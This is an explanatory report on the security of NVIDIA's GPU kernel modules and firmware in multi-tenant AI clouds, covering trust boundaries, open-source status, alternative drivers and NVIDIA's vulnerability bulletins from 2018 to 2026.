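# Security of GPU drivers and firmware running with kernel privilege in shared AI clouds

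## What runs with kernel privilege when a cloud rents out a GPU?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor with thousands of small arithmetic units that work in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but their design also suits the arithmetic of AI models, and most large models now train and run on them. Cloud companies install GPUs in servers and rent them out. A customer's program reaches the rented GPU through a driver, the software that operates a particular kind of hardware. The GPU's maker, which is NVIDIA for most AI servers, writes the driver.

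The driver matters for security because part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which divides the machine's memory, processor time and devices among programs. The processor enforces that division with separate modes. Ordinary programs run in user mode, or "user space", where the processor blocks them from memory that the kernel has not assigned to them. The kernel runs in a mode with access to all of the machine's memory and devices. That access is called kernel privilege, and the mode is called ring 0 on Intel and AMD processors. A kernel module is code that an administrator loads into the running kernel, where it has full kernel privilege. Nothing isolates a module from the rest of the kernel, so a bug in a module can do as much damage as a bug in the kernel's own code. On Linux, NVIDIA's driver includes several such modules.

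A trusted computing base is all the code and hardware that must behave correctly for a security promise to hold. A component is "trusted" if the promise depends on it, whether or not it deserves trust. A cloud typically promises that one customer cannot read another's data. If both customers' programs call the same GPU driver, the trusted computing base includes that driver and the GPU's firmware, the built-in software that runs on the card itself.

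A tenant is a customer whose programs run on hardware that also serves other customers, at the same time or in turn. The host is the physical server. Clouds separate the tenants on a host in two main ways, with containers or with virtual machines. A container is an isolated set of processes that has its own view of files, processes and the network but shares the host's kernel with other containers. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines and keeps them apart.

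A device can also read or write host memory through direct memory access (DMA), which bypasses the processor and so is not governed by the processor's modes. A GPU can use DMA to fetch training data while the processor does other work. A device with unlimited DMA could read all of host memory, including the kernel's. The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of host memory a device can reach by DMA, but it does not protect memory that the driver has opened to the GPU.

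### The parts of NVIDIA's stack

*Glider* (2014), a proposal to restructure GPU drivers as libraries, divides a driver's work into hardware initialisation, resource management for applications, and resource isolation. NVIDIA spreads those functions across software that runs in the tenant's process, in the host's kernel and on the card.

The CUDA libraries run in the tenant's process, with no more privilege than the program that loads them. CUDA is NVIDIA's programming interface for computation on GPUs, and frameworks such as PyTorch call it. The libraries include a user-space driver, whose source NVIDIA does not publish. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, found that this driver handles most CUDA requests itself. It calls the kernel only for operations that need the operating system's privilege, such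 as memory mapping.

The kernel part of NVIDIA's driver consists of five modules, according to the *Kernel Modules* page of its current installation guide. Two of them handle the computing work. The main module, nvidia.ko, gives the rest of the stack low-level access to the hardware. nvidia-uvm.ko manages "unified virtual memory", in which the processor and the GPU use the same addresses and the driver moves data to whichever needs it. nvidia-modeset.ko and nvidia-drm.ko mostly serve displays, and nvidia-peermem.ko lets network adapters exchange data with GPU memory directly. NVIDIA publishes the modules' source code, which had about 1.15 million lines of C in one 2024 version, according to Debian's *uvm.c* page.

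The third place is the card. Recent NVIDIA GPUs contain a small control processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP), which runs NVIDIA's closed GSP firmware. NVIDIA's commit message, quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*, describes the driver's central component, the resource manager, as split between the host's processor and the GSP. The firmware takes over GPU initialisation and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the host, and according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* it is the default on every GPU that supports it. The firmware files come with the driver. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) instrumented the driver in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* and worked out that on the H100, a data-centre GPU, the kernel module passes these files to a separate security processor on the card, which checks NVIDIA's signature before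 the GSP starts.

Strictly speaking, only the modules run with kernel privilege. The GSP is a separate processor and never enters ring 0. It is still relevant here because it controls the GPU, can reach host memory by DMA, and exchanges messages with a kernel module that acts on what it receives.

### One memory allocation, step by step

Suppose a tenant's program calls `cudaMalloc`, the CUDA function that reserves GPU memory, to request 64 megabytes. The first half of the route below follows gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023). gVisor is a Google project that runs containers inside a sandbox, and its developers had to map NVIDIA's kernel interface before they could support GPUs. "Trust crossing" marks each point where a more trusted component interprets data from a less trusted one.

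1. The CUDA library opens the device files. A device file is an entry in the file system that stands for a piece of hardware, and a program that has opened one can send commands to the driver behind it. The file `/dev/nvidiactl` stands for the driver as a whole, `/dev/nvidia0` for the first GPU, and `/dev/nvidia-uvm` for the unified memory system. The first two lead to nvidia.ko and the last to nvidia-uvm.ko.

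2. The library describes the request in a data structure in the program's own memory and makes an ioctl, the system call by which a program sends device-specific commands to a driver. NVIDIA's driver models everything as objects (a client, a GPU, an address space, a block of memory) and gives each a numeric handle. A request to create an object includes the class of the object and a pointer to further parameters, whose layout differs from class to class. *Trust crossing, tenant to kernel:* nvidia.ko interprets numbers, handles and pointers that the tenant supplied. NVIDIA wrote the library, but the tenant need not use it. The security firm Quarkslab points out that the published header files are basis enough for a program to make the calls directly, and that most of the commands are open to unprivileged users. The kernel module therefore has to treat every field as potentially hostile.

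3. Inside the kernel, the entry function of nvidia.ko deals with a few commands and delegates the majority to the resource manager. By default the resource manager stops one open `/dev/nvidiactl` file from using objects that another created. This check is a good part of what separates two tenants who call the same driver, and it is ordinary C code in the same module. If the request passes, the driver creates a memory object and assigns physical memory on the card to it.

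4. For work that belongs to the firmware, the driver sends the GSP a message. The two share a region of host memory that contains a command queue, which the driver fills, and a status queue, which the GSP fills. Gu and colleagues extracted the encodings of 1,588 command types for this channel from NVIDIA's development kit. Their account does not establish that every allocation sends a message, so this step is the route for delegated work and some calls to `cudaMalloc` may skip it. *Trust crossing, kernel to firmware:* the GSP interprets a command from the kernel module, and some of its parameters may have started out in the tenant's request.

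5. The GSP carries out the command and puts a reply in the status queue, and the driver copies the reply out and acts on it. *Trust crossing, device to kernel:* here the data flows back from the card into ring 0. A driver that assumes only NVIDIA's signed firmware can write to the queue has little reason to check the contents. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, inspected the driver by hand and found dozens of places where it used values from the GPU without validating them.

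6. The memory now has a physical location, but the tenant's GPU code cannot reach it yet. GPU code works with virtual addresses, as ordinary programs do, and the card's memory management unit translates them by looking them up in a page table. In the minimal CUDA program that gVisor's developers traced, the library makes further ioctls on `/dev/nvidia-uvm`, one of which maps memory that nvidia.ko allocated into the unified address space. *Trust crossing, tenant to kernel again:* a second module interprets the tenant's addresses and handles, and calls the first module to look up what they refer to. One of the bugs that Quarkslab reported in 2025 was in this call. The code assumed that every block of memory belongs to some GPU, and one class of memory belongs to none.

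7. The unified memory module fills in the page table. It does so indirectly, by preparing commands for a copy engine, a unit on the GPU that moves data, and the copy engine writes the entries. Each entry holds the number of a physical page together with flags. One flag makes the page read-only, and a two-bit field records whether the page is in the card's memory or in the host's. The driver uses pages of 2 megabytes for `cudaMalloc`, so the 64 megabytes in this example need 32 entries. The page tables are themselves in GPU memory, as are the tenants' data.

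8. The library returns the new virtual address to the program. From then on, the card's memory management unit translates the address whenever the tenant's GPU code uses it.

In a variant of this route, a program gives the GPU access to some of the program's own host memory instead of asking for memory on the card. The driver takes the address from the program and has the kernel pin the pages, which keeps them in place and prevents the kernel from moving them to disk. The driver then sets up the translation that lets the GPU reach the pages by DMA. The pages stay pinned as long as the driver's object exists. If the driver released them while the GPU could still reach them, the GPU would keep its access after the kernel had given the memory to another program. That would be a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, though here the GPU would be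 the one using it.

Once memory is set up, most GPU work bypasses the kernel. The driver maps a control register, the "doorbell", into the program's address space. The library writes GPU commands into a buffer, updates a pointer and writes to the doorbell, and the GPU fetches the commands. These commands cross a trust boundary from the tenant to the GPU hardware without the kernel checking them, and the page tables confine what they can access. To record this traffic, Yan and colleagues had to modify the kernel module and set a processor watchpoint that paused the program at each doorbell write. A cloud operator who logs system calls will therefore see a tenant set up memory and channels but miss nearly all of the work that follows. Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon*, a 2026 blog post by a company that sells driver isolation, describes every CUDA call as an ioctl into ring 0.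 This overstates how often the kernel is involved but not the exposure, since a single malformed ioctl is enough for an attack.

### Why a container reaches the driver directly

Most programs in containers never use a hardware driver's own interface. They open files and network connections, and the kernel's general code turns those requests into commands for a particular disk or network card. CUDA has no such general layer. NVIDIA's user-space library and kernel modules communicate through a private protocol that can change between releases, so both must come from the same driver version. To use CUDA, a container must be able to open `/dev/nvidiactl`, `/dev/nvidia0` and `/dev/nvidia-uvm`.

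When a GPU container starts under Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers across many servers, a component of NVIDIA's Container Toolkit places the device files inside it. The component also adds the host's copies of the driver libraries and changes the kernel's device rules to let the container use the GPU. The security company Wiz notes that this set-up code runs from the host before the container's own restrictions are fully in force. The toolkit is therefore an attack surface separate from the driver.

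None of the usual container restrictions then separates the tenant from nvidia.ko. Namespaces, the kernel feature that gives a container its own view of the system, can hide other tenants' files and processes, but they do not inspect what the container sends to a device it is allowed to use. Linux's system call filters can restrict a process to a list of permitted ioctl commands, which removes driver features the tenant does not need. But the filters cannot follow pointers into memory, where NVIDIA's interface puts much of the information that determines what a command does. A single permitted command, `NV_ESC_RM_CONTROL`, is in effect a second layer of ioctls. gVisor's developers counted more than forty different operations that one minimal CUDA program performed through it.

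gVisor itself shows how far a stronger container can go. It intercepts a program's system calls and handles them in a substitute kernel in user space, so that most flaws in the Linux kernel are out of the tenant's reach. For GPU calls it copies the parameters and issues the same ioctl to the host's NVIDIA driver. A flaw in a feature that gVisor does not support is blocked, but a flaw in one that it forwards stays reachable, and gVisor's *GPU Support* page tells users to keep the NVIDIA driver up to date with or without the sandbox.

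### Two places to put the driver

The consequences of a driver flaw depend on whose kernel the driver runs in.

When several tenants' containers run on one host, they all call the same nvidia.ko driver in the host's kernel, even if the tenants have separate GPUs. A tenant who gains kernel privilege through the driver controls the whole machine, including every other customer's containers.

The alternative is passthrough, in which the hypervisor gives a whole GPU to one virtual machine and that machine's kernel runs the driver. Google's Compute Engine exposes its GPUs this way, according to gVisor's 2023 document. A tenant who rents such a machine is usually its administrator and can already load any kernel module, so a flaw in nvidia.ko gives that tenant no new privileges. It could still help an outsider who has broken into a low-privilege service on the machine. To reach other customers,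 the tenant would have to get past the hypervisor or the IOMMU, or leave something on the card that affects the next renter.

Passthrough also changes which crossings in the trace matter most to the cloud. The tenant controls the guest kernel and can send the GSP any message, with no trusted driver to check it first. The step from kernel to firmware, which is internal to the cloud on a shared host, becomes a boundary between the customer and the cloud's hardware.

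The two arrangements can also nest. A company might rent a passthrough virtual machine from a large cloud and run containers for several of its own customers inside it. The large cloud still has one tenant in that virtual machine, but the tenant's customers share a kernel and a driver. A customer therefore needs to know whether anyone else's code calls the same copy of nvidia.ko, not just whether the service uses virtual machines. NVIDIA's methods for splitting one GPU among tenants, MIG and vGPU, fall between the two arrangements, as does confidential computing, which aims to protect a tenant's data from the host itself.

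### What an attacker wants from the host

Control of a shared host is valuable to an attacker mainly because it exposes other tenants' data. The host's kernel manages the memory of every container, so an attacker with kernel privilege can read all of it, including users' prompts, the model's answers, and any private documents customers have supplied for training.

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, may be worth more than any of that, since they can cost millions of dollars to produce and are easily copied. Encrypting them on disk doesn't protect them while the model is running. A GPU computes on unencrypted data, as Gu and colleagues explain, so the weights stay readable in GPU memory. Outside confidential computing mode, host administrators can freely read and change the GPU's memory and control registers, and an intruder with kernel privilege can do the same.

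An attacker who breaks into one server can use a powerful enough credential to reach a customer's storage or the system that manages the rest of the cluster. Edera lists credentials such as Kubernetes service accounts, cloud access roles and storage keys among the things a GPU cloud has to protect.

Lin and colleagues demonstrated several of these gains on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card that some clouds also rent out. With the card's error correction switched off, they corrupted its page tables by inducing errors in its memory chips. Once they could read all of the GPU's memory, they recovered the private key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges that another process ran on the GPU, and they extracted weights from a running language model server. They then gained full administrator control of the host. Their access to GPU memory also let them alter other people's computations. By changing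 one instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library, they cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The models' running time changed by less than 7%, and their weights, which an owner might check, were unchanged.

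## How much code must be trusted, and how much of it can outsiders read?

A tenant on a shared GPU host depends on the Linux kernel, NVIDIA's kernel modules and the GSP firmware all behaving correctly. The amount of code roughly indicates how many mistakes it contains and how long it would take a reviewer to look for them. NVIDIA publishes the source of its kernel modules, but it distributes the firmware only as a binary, which is compiled code that is slow and difficult for people to read.

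### How large the code is

The Linux kernel is by far the largest piece of code that must be trusted. The technology blogger sk ran four counting tools on the first test release of version 7.2 (*Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, 2026). Two of them agreed on about 42.6 million lines, of which roughly 32.4 million are code and the rest are comments and blank lines. A third, cloc, counted 40.4 million, mainly because by default it does not recognise Device Tree files, which describe a particular board's hardware.

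NVIDIA's published modules have 1.15 million lines in the 2024 version that Debian carries, equivalent to under 3% of the kernel's 42.6 million. Their share of the code that actually runs on a GPU server is higher, because the server always loads them. Most of the kernel consists of drivers for hardware that a given machine does not have, and many of those drivers load only when the hardware is present. By comparison, seL4, a kernel that can serve as a minimal hypervisor and whose developers proved its correctness mathematically, has roughly 10,000 lines.

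Line counts are a poor guide to risk when the lines differ in kind. AMD's driver is the largest in Linux, at about 6.35 million lines by sk's account. That is more than five times the size of NVIDIA's published modules, but it doesn't mean the driver has five times as many flaws. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, has pointed out that register definitions made up about a third of one large batch of changes that included AMD's driver. These files are mostly machine-generated lists of names and numbers, with no logic to get wrong. Line counts also don't show which code a tenant can reach, such as the code that handles an ioctl, where one unchecked field matters more than 100,000 lines of register names.

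The source code of the GSP firmware is not public, so outsiders can measure only the size of the compiled file. In May 2022 a developer measured the files in NVIDIA's driver release 515.43.04 for the blog threedots.ovh. The firmware image was 39 MB, most of it data. The file's table of contents lists a main code section of about 9.7 MB and a data section of about 29 MB. The open-source part of the main kernel module compiled to 6.3 MB, including its data. The firmware and the module run on different kinds of processor, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that more of the driver's core was already closed than open.

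| Component | Size | Published as |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel 7.2, first test release | 42.6 million lines | source |
| AMD's kernel driver (part of Linux) | 6.35 million lines | source |
| NVIDIA's open kernel modules, 2024 | 1.15 million lines | source |
| Core of nvidia.ko, open version, 2022 | 6.3 MB | source and binary |
| Core of nvidia.ko, proprietary version, 2022 | 44 MB | binary |
| GSP firmware, 2022 | 39 MB, of which about 9.7 MB is the main code section | binary |

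### What NVIDIA has opened

Most new installations of NVIDIA's driver now use open-source kernel modules, but the firmware is closed. People who write about GPU security often describe the whole driver as closed. Edera's blog post, for example, is right about the firmware but also calls the kernel modules "proprietary, closed-source", which was accurate before May 2022.

With driver release 515, NVIDIA began publishing the source of its Linux kernel modules under the GPL and the MIT licence, either of which allows anyone to read, change and redistribute the code. The company considered the code ready for production on Turing and Ampere data-centre GPUs, but only "alpha" quality on gaming and workstation cards. The proprietary modules stayed available, and the installer let users choose either version.

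Two years later the open version became the default. In *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules*, Armstrong (2024) announced the change for release 560 and reported that applications ran at least as fast on the open modules as on the proprietary ones. According to NVIDIA's *Unix graphics feature deprecation schedule*, the installer selects the open modules if they can drive every GPU in the machine. For GPU virtualisation, NVIDIA recommended them only from the Ada generation onward.

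Which modules a cloud runs therefore depends on the age of its GPUs:

| GPU generation | Kernel modules |
|---|---|
| Maxwell, Pascal, Volta (including the V100) | proprietary only |
| Turing, Ampere (A100), Ada, Hopper (H100) | either; NVIDIA recommends the open ones |
| Blackwell and later | open only |

The Grace Hopper platform, which joins a Hopper GPU to NVIDIA's own CPU, also requires the open modules. A cloud that still rents out V100s is in the worst position, because it has to run a closed module and NVIDIA has announced that release 580 is the last to support that generation. On an H100, the operator can choose the open or closed version, unless the cloud offers NVIDIA's confidential computing, which NVIDIA supports only on the open one. An administrator can check which version a machine runs by reading the licence field of the loaded module.

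NVIDIA develops the driver in private, in a code base shared by the open and proprietary versions, and publishes a snapshot of the source with each release. According to the notes that accompany the source, NVIDIA also puts the shared code through "various processing" before publication. Outsiders can submit changes, but an accepted change may not appear as a separate entry in the public history. A reviewer can therefore see that a function differs from the last release, but often can't tell who changed it or why.

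NVIDIA's modules are also not part of Linux. When NVIDIA released them, it acknowledged that the code did not follow the kernel's design conventions and was "not a candidate" for inclusion. So the kernel's maintainers, who review every driver in Linux, have never had to approve it.

### Where the closed code went

NVIDIA could publish its kernel modules partly because it had already moved much of their work to the GSP. The company credits the release to the GSP's gradual introduction over the previous year. The open modules contain only the version of the driver that delegates to the GSP, so they do not work on GPUs older than Turing, the first generation to have one.

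In 2022, the core of the main module was 44 MB in the proprietary version and 6.3 MB in the open one, partly because code had moved into the GSP firmware. The proprietary file was also larger because it supported older GPUs and contained the firmware for the card's other small processors. Still, threedots.ovh concluded that NVIDIA had offloaded "a significant chunk of the driver". This let NVIDIA keep that part secret without running any closed code in the host's kernel.

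On a machine with NVIDIA's open kernel modules, an auditor can read all of the company's code that runs in ring 0, and a cloud operator can compile it instead of trusting NVIDIA's precompiled copy. But the total amount of trusted code did not shrink, and much of it moved into firmware whose source outsiders cannot read.

The firmware remains large. Phoronix reported that when NVIDIA contributed GSP firmware to the Linux project's firmware collection in 2023, the files for the Turing, Ampere and Ada generations totaled 62 MB. Because the interface between the firmware and the driver can change with every release, each kernel driver works only with the firmware versions its developers built it to support.

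Besides the GSP firmware, NVIDIA keeps the user-space libraries, the vGPU manager and the proprietary kernel modules closed. The libraries matter least for the safety of the host, since a hostile tenant can bypass them. The vGPU manager matters more, because it runs on the host and handles requests from several tenants' virtual machines. NVIDIA builds the proprietary modules from the same source as the open ones, so a reviewer can learn a good deal about them from the published code.

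### Other vendors

AMD went further by making its kernel driver, amdgpu, part of Linux, where changes go through public review and leave a record of who made them and why. But the driver is so large that hardly anyone can have read all of it. Phoronix's *Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines Of Code* reports that it grew from four million lines to more than six million in less than four years and makes up 15% of the kernel in Linux 7.0.

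AMD's GPUs also need closed firmware. In 2023, the firmware for every AMD GPU that Linux supported, going back more than a decade, took up 80 MB, compared with 62 MB for three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The comparison is weak evidence, because neither figure separates code from data.

Like AMD's, Intel's GPU drivers (i915 and the newer xe) are part of Linux, and their firmware comes as binaries. Amazon publishes the source of the kernel driver for its Trainium and Inferentia AI chips but maintains it outside Linux. Google distributes libtpu, the library through which programs use its TPU chips, as a binary.

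NVIDIA is now much closer to AMD and Intel on ring 0 code than its reputation suggests. However, its driver still gets less review before release, and its user-space software is less open.

### Alternatives to NVIDIA's kernel modules

A cloud that distrusts NVIDIA's kernel modules might hope to replace them. It has three alternatives to consider.

Nouveau is the oldest. Its developers started around 2009 and had to work out by experiment how the hardware behaved, since NVIDIA published almost nothing. The driver is part of Linux and can now use the GSP firmware, which it needs for GPUs from the Ada generation onward. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* cites one of NVIDIA's published header files when it describes the message queues between the driver and the GSP, so the source release has helped the project directly. The release also helped developers at the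 consultancy Collabora write NVK, an open user-space driver for the Vulkan graphics interface, almost from scratch. But Nouveau does not support CUDA, and without CUDA an AI cloud can run very little of its customers' software. NVIDIA gives the project some documentation and patches. In the NVIDIA forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, a member of its staff called this help "pretty modest".

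Nova is the intended successor to Nouveau. Its developers, some of whom work for NVIDIA, are writing it in Rust, which prevents many memory errors. According to Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver*, it will support only GPUs that have a GSP. Parts of Nova are already in Linux, and work was continuing in October 2026, when the directory that handles the GSP held about 6,500 lines. The driver is small because the firmware does so much. Nova loads NVIDIA's GSP firmware, and the *History log of /linux/drivers/gpu/nova-core/gsp.rs* records an update to version r570.144. Nova therefore replaces only code that outsiders can already read, and still depends on firmware that they can't. It may one day give clouds a smaller and safer kernel driver, but CUDA programs can't use it yet.

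The newest alternative, nvdriver, does run CUDA. It replaces nvidia.ko and is written mostly in Rust. Its developers used AI to help reverse-engineer NVIDIA's driver. According to Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026), existing CUDA libraries and applications work with it unmodified, and it targets nine generations of GPU. It still needs NVIDIA's closed libraries and firmware.

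For InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From You?*, Mark Bartlett read the code and the public bug reports and found that much less than that worked on 1 December 2026. The developers had verified the driver on real hardware only for the V100. For other families, they had compared their code with NVIDIA's machine code in an emulator. One volunteer got CUDA running on an RTX 3090, a gaming card, but only with a patched copy of NVIDIA's library, and the machine froze when one GPU read another's memory. On one Ada card and one Turing card, the firmware never started.

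No cloud should offer nvdriver to customers in its current state. By default it runs the V100's memory at 1,107 MHz instead of the standard 877.5 MHz, and at that speed one tester's card hung and produced invalid numbers. The driver lowers the speed only after the GPU reports a fault, when the customer's job has already failed. The project also removes restrictions in NVIDIA's software, including licence checks for vGPU, which a commercial cloud could hardly ignore. For production, NVIDIA recommends its own open kernel modules with its closed user-space software, and at the end of 2026 a cloud that sells CUDA has no practical alternative.

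### Does published source make the driver safer?

NVIDIA argued in 2022 that publishing the source code would improve the driver's security through "input and reviews from the Linux end-user community". Some of that review has happened. Quarkslab researchers used the published headers to find two flaws, which NVIDIA fixed in October 2025. They could also read the fix, which added a safer version of a faulty function but used it in only one place. Quarkslab warned that other callers of the old function might still be vulnerable. Someone with only the binary could have reached the same conclusion, but with much more work.

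Outsiders can also use static analysis tools, which search source code for likely errors without running it, and NVIDIA accepts reports of what the tools find. gVisor's developers could restrict containers to a list of known driver commands because they could look up the commands.

The same history also gives reasons for doubt. Lin and colleagues found the driver's dozens of unchecked GPU values by reading the code, which is a success for openness. But they published in 2026, four years after the first source release, and apparently nobody had looked for this problem and had it fixed in the meantime. Reviewing more than a million lines of C takes time and specialist skill, and a licence to read the code provides neither. A rise in reported flaws could mean that the code got worse or that more people were checking it, so the counts alone can't show whether openness has made the driver safer.

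Attackers can also read the source and compare each snapshot with the previous one to see what a security fix changed, then exploit the flaw in clouds that have not yet updated. Choosing the proprietary modules instead gives an operator little protection, since they come from the same code base.

The case for secrecy depends on closed code being too hard for attackers to study. NVIDIA tried to make it harder by obfuscating function names in the proprietary module. But nvdriver works best on the V100, a card that the open modules never supported, so its developers presumably recovered at least part of the V100 code from the proprietary binary, with help from AI. If a small volunteer project can do this, a well-funded attacker can too, and could study the GSP firmware in the same way. Keeping the source closed now mostly hinders people with less money or less motive to persist, such as academic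 researchers and a cloud's own security staff. Publishing the source probably helps defenders more than attackers, provided that someone pays for people to review it.

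## What does the record of GPU driver vulnerabilities show?

NVIDIA has disclosed nearly 400 flaws in its GPU drivers and closely related software in bulletins since 2018. Each flaw has a public identifier, called a CVE number, and a CVSS score, which rates its severity from 0 to 10. A score of 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 or more is Critical. The totals are easy to misread, and a few older cases show more clearly what goes wrong.

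### Early cases, 2006 to 2021

In October 2006 the security company Rapid7 published an advisory on NVIDIA's binary Linux driver. When drawing text, the driver used a character width supplied by the program and did not check that the result would fit in memory. An attacker could take over the machine with an oversized character, possibly one sent from a web page. Rapid7 called the driver an unacceptable security risk, partly because users had reported many crashes that NVIDIA had not fixed. AKAOMA's *nvidia CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* dates NVIDIA's earliest CVE to the same week.

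In August 2012 Dave Airlie, who works on Linux's own graphics drivers, published an exploit on behalf of an anonymous researcher who had sent it to NVIDIA more than a month earlier and received no reply. NVIDIA's driver failed to stop programs with access to the GPU's device file from changing a hardware setting that determined which part of the host's physical memory they could reach through the card. A program could use this to write to the kernel's memory. The processor's separation of user mode from kernel mode did not prevent this, because the program wrote through the card.

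Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, published a study of NVIDIA's Windows driver in 2017. The study focused on DxgkDdiEscape, a Windows interface that lets a graphics library send data to its kernel driver in any format the vendor chooses. The operating system can't check a format that only the vendor understands, so the driver must do all the checking, as it must for NVIDIA's private ioctls on Linux.

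Two NVIDIA bulletins from before 2018 describe the mistakes that followed. In bulletin 4278, which the vulnerability database Vulners reproduces, five of the six flaws were in the driver's handler for this interface. In some places the code used a number from the program as an array index without checking it, and in others it did not check the size of the data it received. The most direct flaw was faulty access control that let an ordinary user reach arbitrary physical memory. Bulletin 4525, also on Vulners, describes a missing permission check with the same result, and NVIDIA scored both flaws 8.8.

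CVE-2021-1056, which NVIDIA disclosed on 7 January 2021, was different because a tenant could exploit it without taking over the host. An operator gives a container one GPU by making only that GPU's device file available to it, on the assumption that a program can't use a GPU whose file it can't open. But nvidia.ko did not completely honour the system's file permissions, according to vuln.today's *Gpu Driver*, so a container could reach a GPU that the operator had not assigned to it. The flaw scored 7.1, lower than the Windows flaws, but it undermined the separation between customers in any cloud that gave each customer's container a separate GPU on a shared host.

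### The bulletins since July 2025

NVIDIA usually announces driver flaws a few times a year, in bulletins that cover Windows, Linux and vGPU, its software for splitting one GPU among virtual machines.

| Bulletin | Flaws | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | at least 12 | 7.8 |
| October 2025 | 9 | 8.2 |
| January 2026 | 5 | 7.8 |
| May 2026 | 14 or 15 | 8.8 |
| 30 September 2026 | 114 | 9.9 |

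The July 2025 bulletin listed several vulnerabilities that could be used to attack the vGPU manager from inside a virtual machine. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) describes one in which a malicious guest could overflow a buffer in the manager and possibly run its own code there. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23285* (2025) describes another in which wrong permissions gave a guest access to "global resources", though NVIDIA expected nothing worse than a denial of service (a crash or hang).

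heise online's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* covers the October 2025 bulletin, in which NVIDIA rated five of the nine flaws High. The flaw that the UAE Cyber Security Council lists with the highest score, 8.2, concerns the way the driver finds DLLs, which are Windows library files. Another of the High flaws was in Project G-Assist, NVIDIA's assistant for PC gamers. Neither matters to a Linux server in an AI cloud. A flaw with a lower score, CVE-2025-23282, was a race condition in the Linux driver that could give a user more privileges.

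Two of the January 2026 flaws matter more to clouds. *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* (Underhill, 2026) describes CVE-2025-33219 as an integer overflow in the Linux kernel module. It affected four supported driver branches and could let an attacker run code with elevated privileges. CVE-2025-33220 was a use-after-free in the vGPU manager that could let a malicious guest compromise the hypervisor on VMware, XenServer, Red Hat and Ubuntu systems. NVIDIA knew of no attacks that used any of the January flaws.

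NVIDIA's bulletin of 30 September 2026 listed 114 flaws, almost four times as many as any earlier bulletin since 2018. According to the Japanese news site Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), 98 were in the display driver, including its kernel layer and firmware. NVIDIA rated 63 of those High and 35 Medium. The other 16 were in the vGPU software. Based on the totals in HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026), 13 of the 16 were High, two were Medium and one was Critical.

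The Critical flaw, CVE-2026-47574, scored 9.9 and was in the vGPU manager for Linux. A guest that takes control of the manager threatens the host and every other customer on the same GPU. For the firmware flaws, outsiders have to trust NVIDIA's claim that the fixes are complete, because the source is closed. The update also covered Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPUs, so clouds that still rent out V100s could apply it.

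### Kinds of flaw

Most of the recent flaws belong to a few classes that also occur in other software. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent each class.

| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | Example | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access | The driver uses an unchecked index or length and reads or writes past the end of a block of memory | CVE-2025-23278, Windows and Linux driver | Checking every index and length |
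| Use-after-free | The driver goes on using memory it has released, which may now hold something else | CVE-2025-33220, vGPU manager | Tracking which code still uses each block |
| Integer overflow | A result is too large for its variable and wraps round to a small number, so the driver may reserve too little memory | CVE-2025-33219, Linux kernel module | Arithmetic that detects the overflow |
| Null or uninitialised pointer | The driver follows an address that no code has set | Three Linux flaws in October 2025 | Checking the pointer before use |
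| Race condition | Two operations overlap, and one changes data that the other has checked or is still using | CVE-2026-24198, Linux driver | Locks around shared data |
| Missing permission check | The driver carries out a valid command for a user who has no right to give it | CVE-2021-1056, Linux kernel module | Checking permission on every route to the resource |

The first four rows are memory errors, the most common kind of flaw. An online index of NVIDIA's bulletins gives standard class numbers for twelve flaws: four from the *Security Bulletin* for July 2025, six from the one for October 2025 and two from the one for January 2026. Eleven of the twelve are memory errors. The index covers only some of the flaws in those bulletins, so the proportion is rough, but Security NEXT describes the September 2026 bulletin as largely memory errors too.

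The classes overlap, so precise totals by class are doubtful. In October 2025 NVIDIA classified one Linux flaw as a "double free", in which the driver releases the same memory twice, although the cause was a race condition. A July flaw in the Windows driver counts as a use-after-free, but an attacker had to win a race to trigger it. Someone who counts causes will find more races than someone who counts effects, and will probably recommend a different remedy. Rust prevents many memory errors, but it doesn't determine which tenant should have access to which GPU.

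Severity also depends on where the driver runs. NVIDIA expected the three Linux null-pointer flaws of October 2025 to cause only a denial of service. On a gamer's PC that means a restart, but a kernel crash on a shared host stops every tenant's work. Some flaws affect only shared hardware. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24197* concerns MIG (Multi-Instance GPU), which divides one GPU into partitions with separate memory and compute units. A bad default setting in the driver could corrupt data or hang the GPU when an operator rearranged the partitions.

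### Yearly counts and their limits

NVIDIA's list of bulletins gives the best yearly totals up to spring 2025. The table counts every CVE in the GPU display driver bulletins, including vGPU flaws, but excludes notices about CPU flaws.

| Year | Flaws in driver bulletins | Largest bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 7 |
| 2019 | 25 | 9 |
| 2020 | 28 | 12 |
| 2021 | 53 | 16 |
| 2022 | 58 | 29 |
| 2023 | 32 | 18 |
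| 2024 | 27 | 10 |
| 2025 | at least 31 | at least 12 |
| 2026, to September | at least 133 | 114 |

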